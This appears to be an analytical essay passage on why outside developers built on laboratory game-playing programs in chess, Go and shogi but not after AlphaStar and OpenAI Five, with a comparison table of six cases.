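Shogi programs are now so strong that moving first is a large advantage. In the finals of the five championships up to 2024, the first player won 58% of the decisive games. In the 2026 final the figure was 83.9%, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*. This is a small sample, as the figure matches 23.5 points from 28 games with draws counting half. But in November Morooka (2026), in *将棋AIが強くなりすぎて、コンピュータ将棋大会は「ハンデ付きでも先手が勝率80％」に*, reported a rate of 80% at computer tournaments even with a handicap. In chess, better play has mostly led to more draws from the normal starting position.

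Hisui won the 2026 tournament of 55 programs on its first entry. Its developer is Yuhei Omori, an engineer at Heroz. It tied with Ryfamate on points and won on a tiebreak.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players build and command hundreds of units at once, each seeing only part of what the other is doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight each other. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019.

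DeepMind and Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, released a public training environment for the game in 2017, so access to the game was not the main obstacle. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes this release and later work by other research groups. That work consists mainly of separate studies, and there is no well-known StarCraft II program that volunteers have kept improving, as they have with Leela and KataGo.

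The training method helps to explain this. AlphaStar first learned from human games. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how DeepMind then refined the program on games by especially strong players before self-play began. During self-play, its main programs trained alongside others whose only purpose was to find weaknesses, in a group that DeepMind called a league. Ordinary self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies in a game like StarCraft II, because one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

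The league needs many more programs and therefore more computing. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names this extra cost as a drawback, and lists three later studies that improved the procedure. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) quotes DeepMind's figures for an early version, in which the league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs for each program, and each program experienced up to 200 years of play. To fit that into two weeks takes

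200 × 365 / 14 ≈ 5,200

games running at normal speed at any moment, or fewer at a higher speed. Each one needs a running copy of StarCraft II, whereas a chess program can work out the position after a move almost instantly.

The chips for the neural networks were less of an obstacle. Each program used sixteen TPUs for 14 days, or about 0.6 chip-years. DeepMind used about 41 chip-years to train AlphaZero in Go, enough for 67 such programs, though the chips may not have been the same type. Facebook used a comparable amount of computation for ELF, and Wu then reduced the amount needed to a fiftieth.

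*TStarBot-X* (2020), a study from Tencent, provides the most direct evidence about copying AlphaStar. The researchers rebuilt AlphaStar's method with far less computing power, and the faithful copy failed. They had to add new techniques, including new roles in the training league, a smaller network and hand-written rules that guided the program's choices. The improved program was competitive enough to test against human players in the two highest ranks, Master and Grandmaster. The researchers released all the code and the trained network.

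AlphaStar may also be harder to copy with little computing power because its network chose actions directly, without searching ahead. Leela and KataGo could start with small, weak networks because search corrected many of the networks' mistakes in play and in training.

No outside team seems to have published a Dota 2 program similar in strength to OpenAI Five. OpenAI published its method but not the network, which it had trained for ten months. The game's publisher also keeps changing Dota 2, so OpenAI had to adapt a partly trained network to new versions, and volunteers would face the same problem. The rules of chess, Go and shogi, by contrast, hardly change.

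### Which conditions made the difference?

This table compares the six results. The entries on existing developers and players' interest are judgements, since nobody has measured either across these games.

| | Deep Blue (chess) | AlphaGo Zero (Go) | AlphaZero (chess) | AlphaZero (shogi) | AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | OpenAI Five (Dota 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
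| Trained program released | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cost of a test game | Low | Low, with a graphics card | Low | Low | Higher | Higher |
| Existing developers | Many | Many | Many | Many | Some | Few |
| Players who want the tool | Many | Many | Many | Many | Few known | Few known |
| Laboratory's aim | Beat the world champion | Learn without human games | One method for several games | One method for several games | Reach top human level in a complex video game | Beat the best human team |
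| What outsiders achieved | A PC program beat the world champion in 2006 | KataGo, probably stronger | Stockfish and Leela, both stronger | Several programs, probably stronger | TStarBot-X and later studies | No known equal |

The first two rows are the same in every column, so they can't explain why the outcomes differ. The laboratories' aims don't explain it either. In each case, the laboratory set out to demonstrate something and stopped trying to win at the game once it had done so, even where it kept using the program for research, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. This left room for outsiders to continue the work in all six cases, but they did so in only some.

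Existing developers, interested players and test games that need little computing do distinguish the board games from the video games. But all three vary together, so the table can't show which matters most. The board games also differ in having fixed rules and letting both players see everything, and their best programs can learn without human games.

In Go, the players and programmers were much the same in 2016 and 2017, but copying took off only after DeepMind published a method that needed no human games. The method itself therefore mattered, although AlphaGo Zero was also simpler and stronger than the first AlphaGo, and either difference could have attracted programmers. In chess, developers who were already competing could manage without the laboratory's method. Deep Blue's design was nearly useless to outsiders, but other chess programs surpassed it anyway.

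Releasing the trained program isn't enough to start a lasting project. *TStarBot-X* came with everything that DeepMind had withheld, but it did not lead to a public effort like KataGo's. Open networks were very useful where a community existed. For example, Leela Zero's volunteers trained on games by Facebook's networks.

It is harder to test whether players' interest made a difference. Hoki writes that many young Go professionals were already using Leela Zero, and a chess or shogi player can use a program to analyse a lost game move by move. It is less clear what a StarCraft II player would learn from a program that makes many small decisions in real time and doesn't search through alternatives. This may explain why fewer people volunteered, but no one has surveyed the players.

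The table has only six cases from three companies, and two of them are the same program playing different games. That is too few to separate the effects of conditions that overlap this much. All six cases became famous, and four come from games that already had large followings of programmers and players. The table leaves out less popular games, where a laboratory's program may have had no successor, so outsiders probably continue this work less often than the table suggests.
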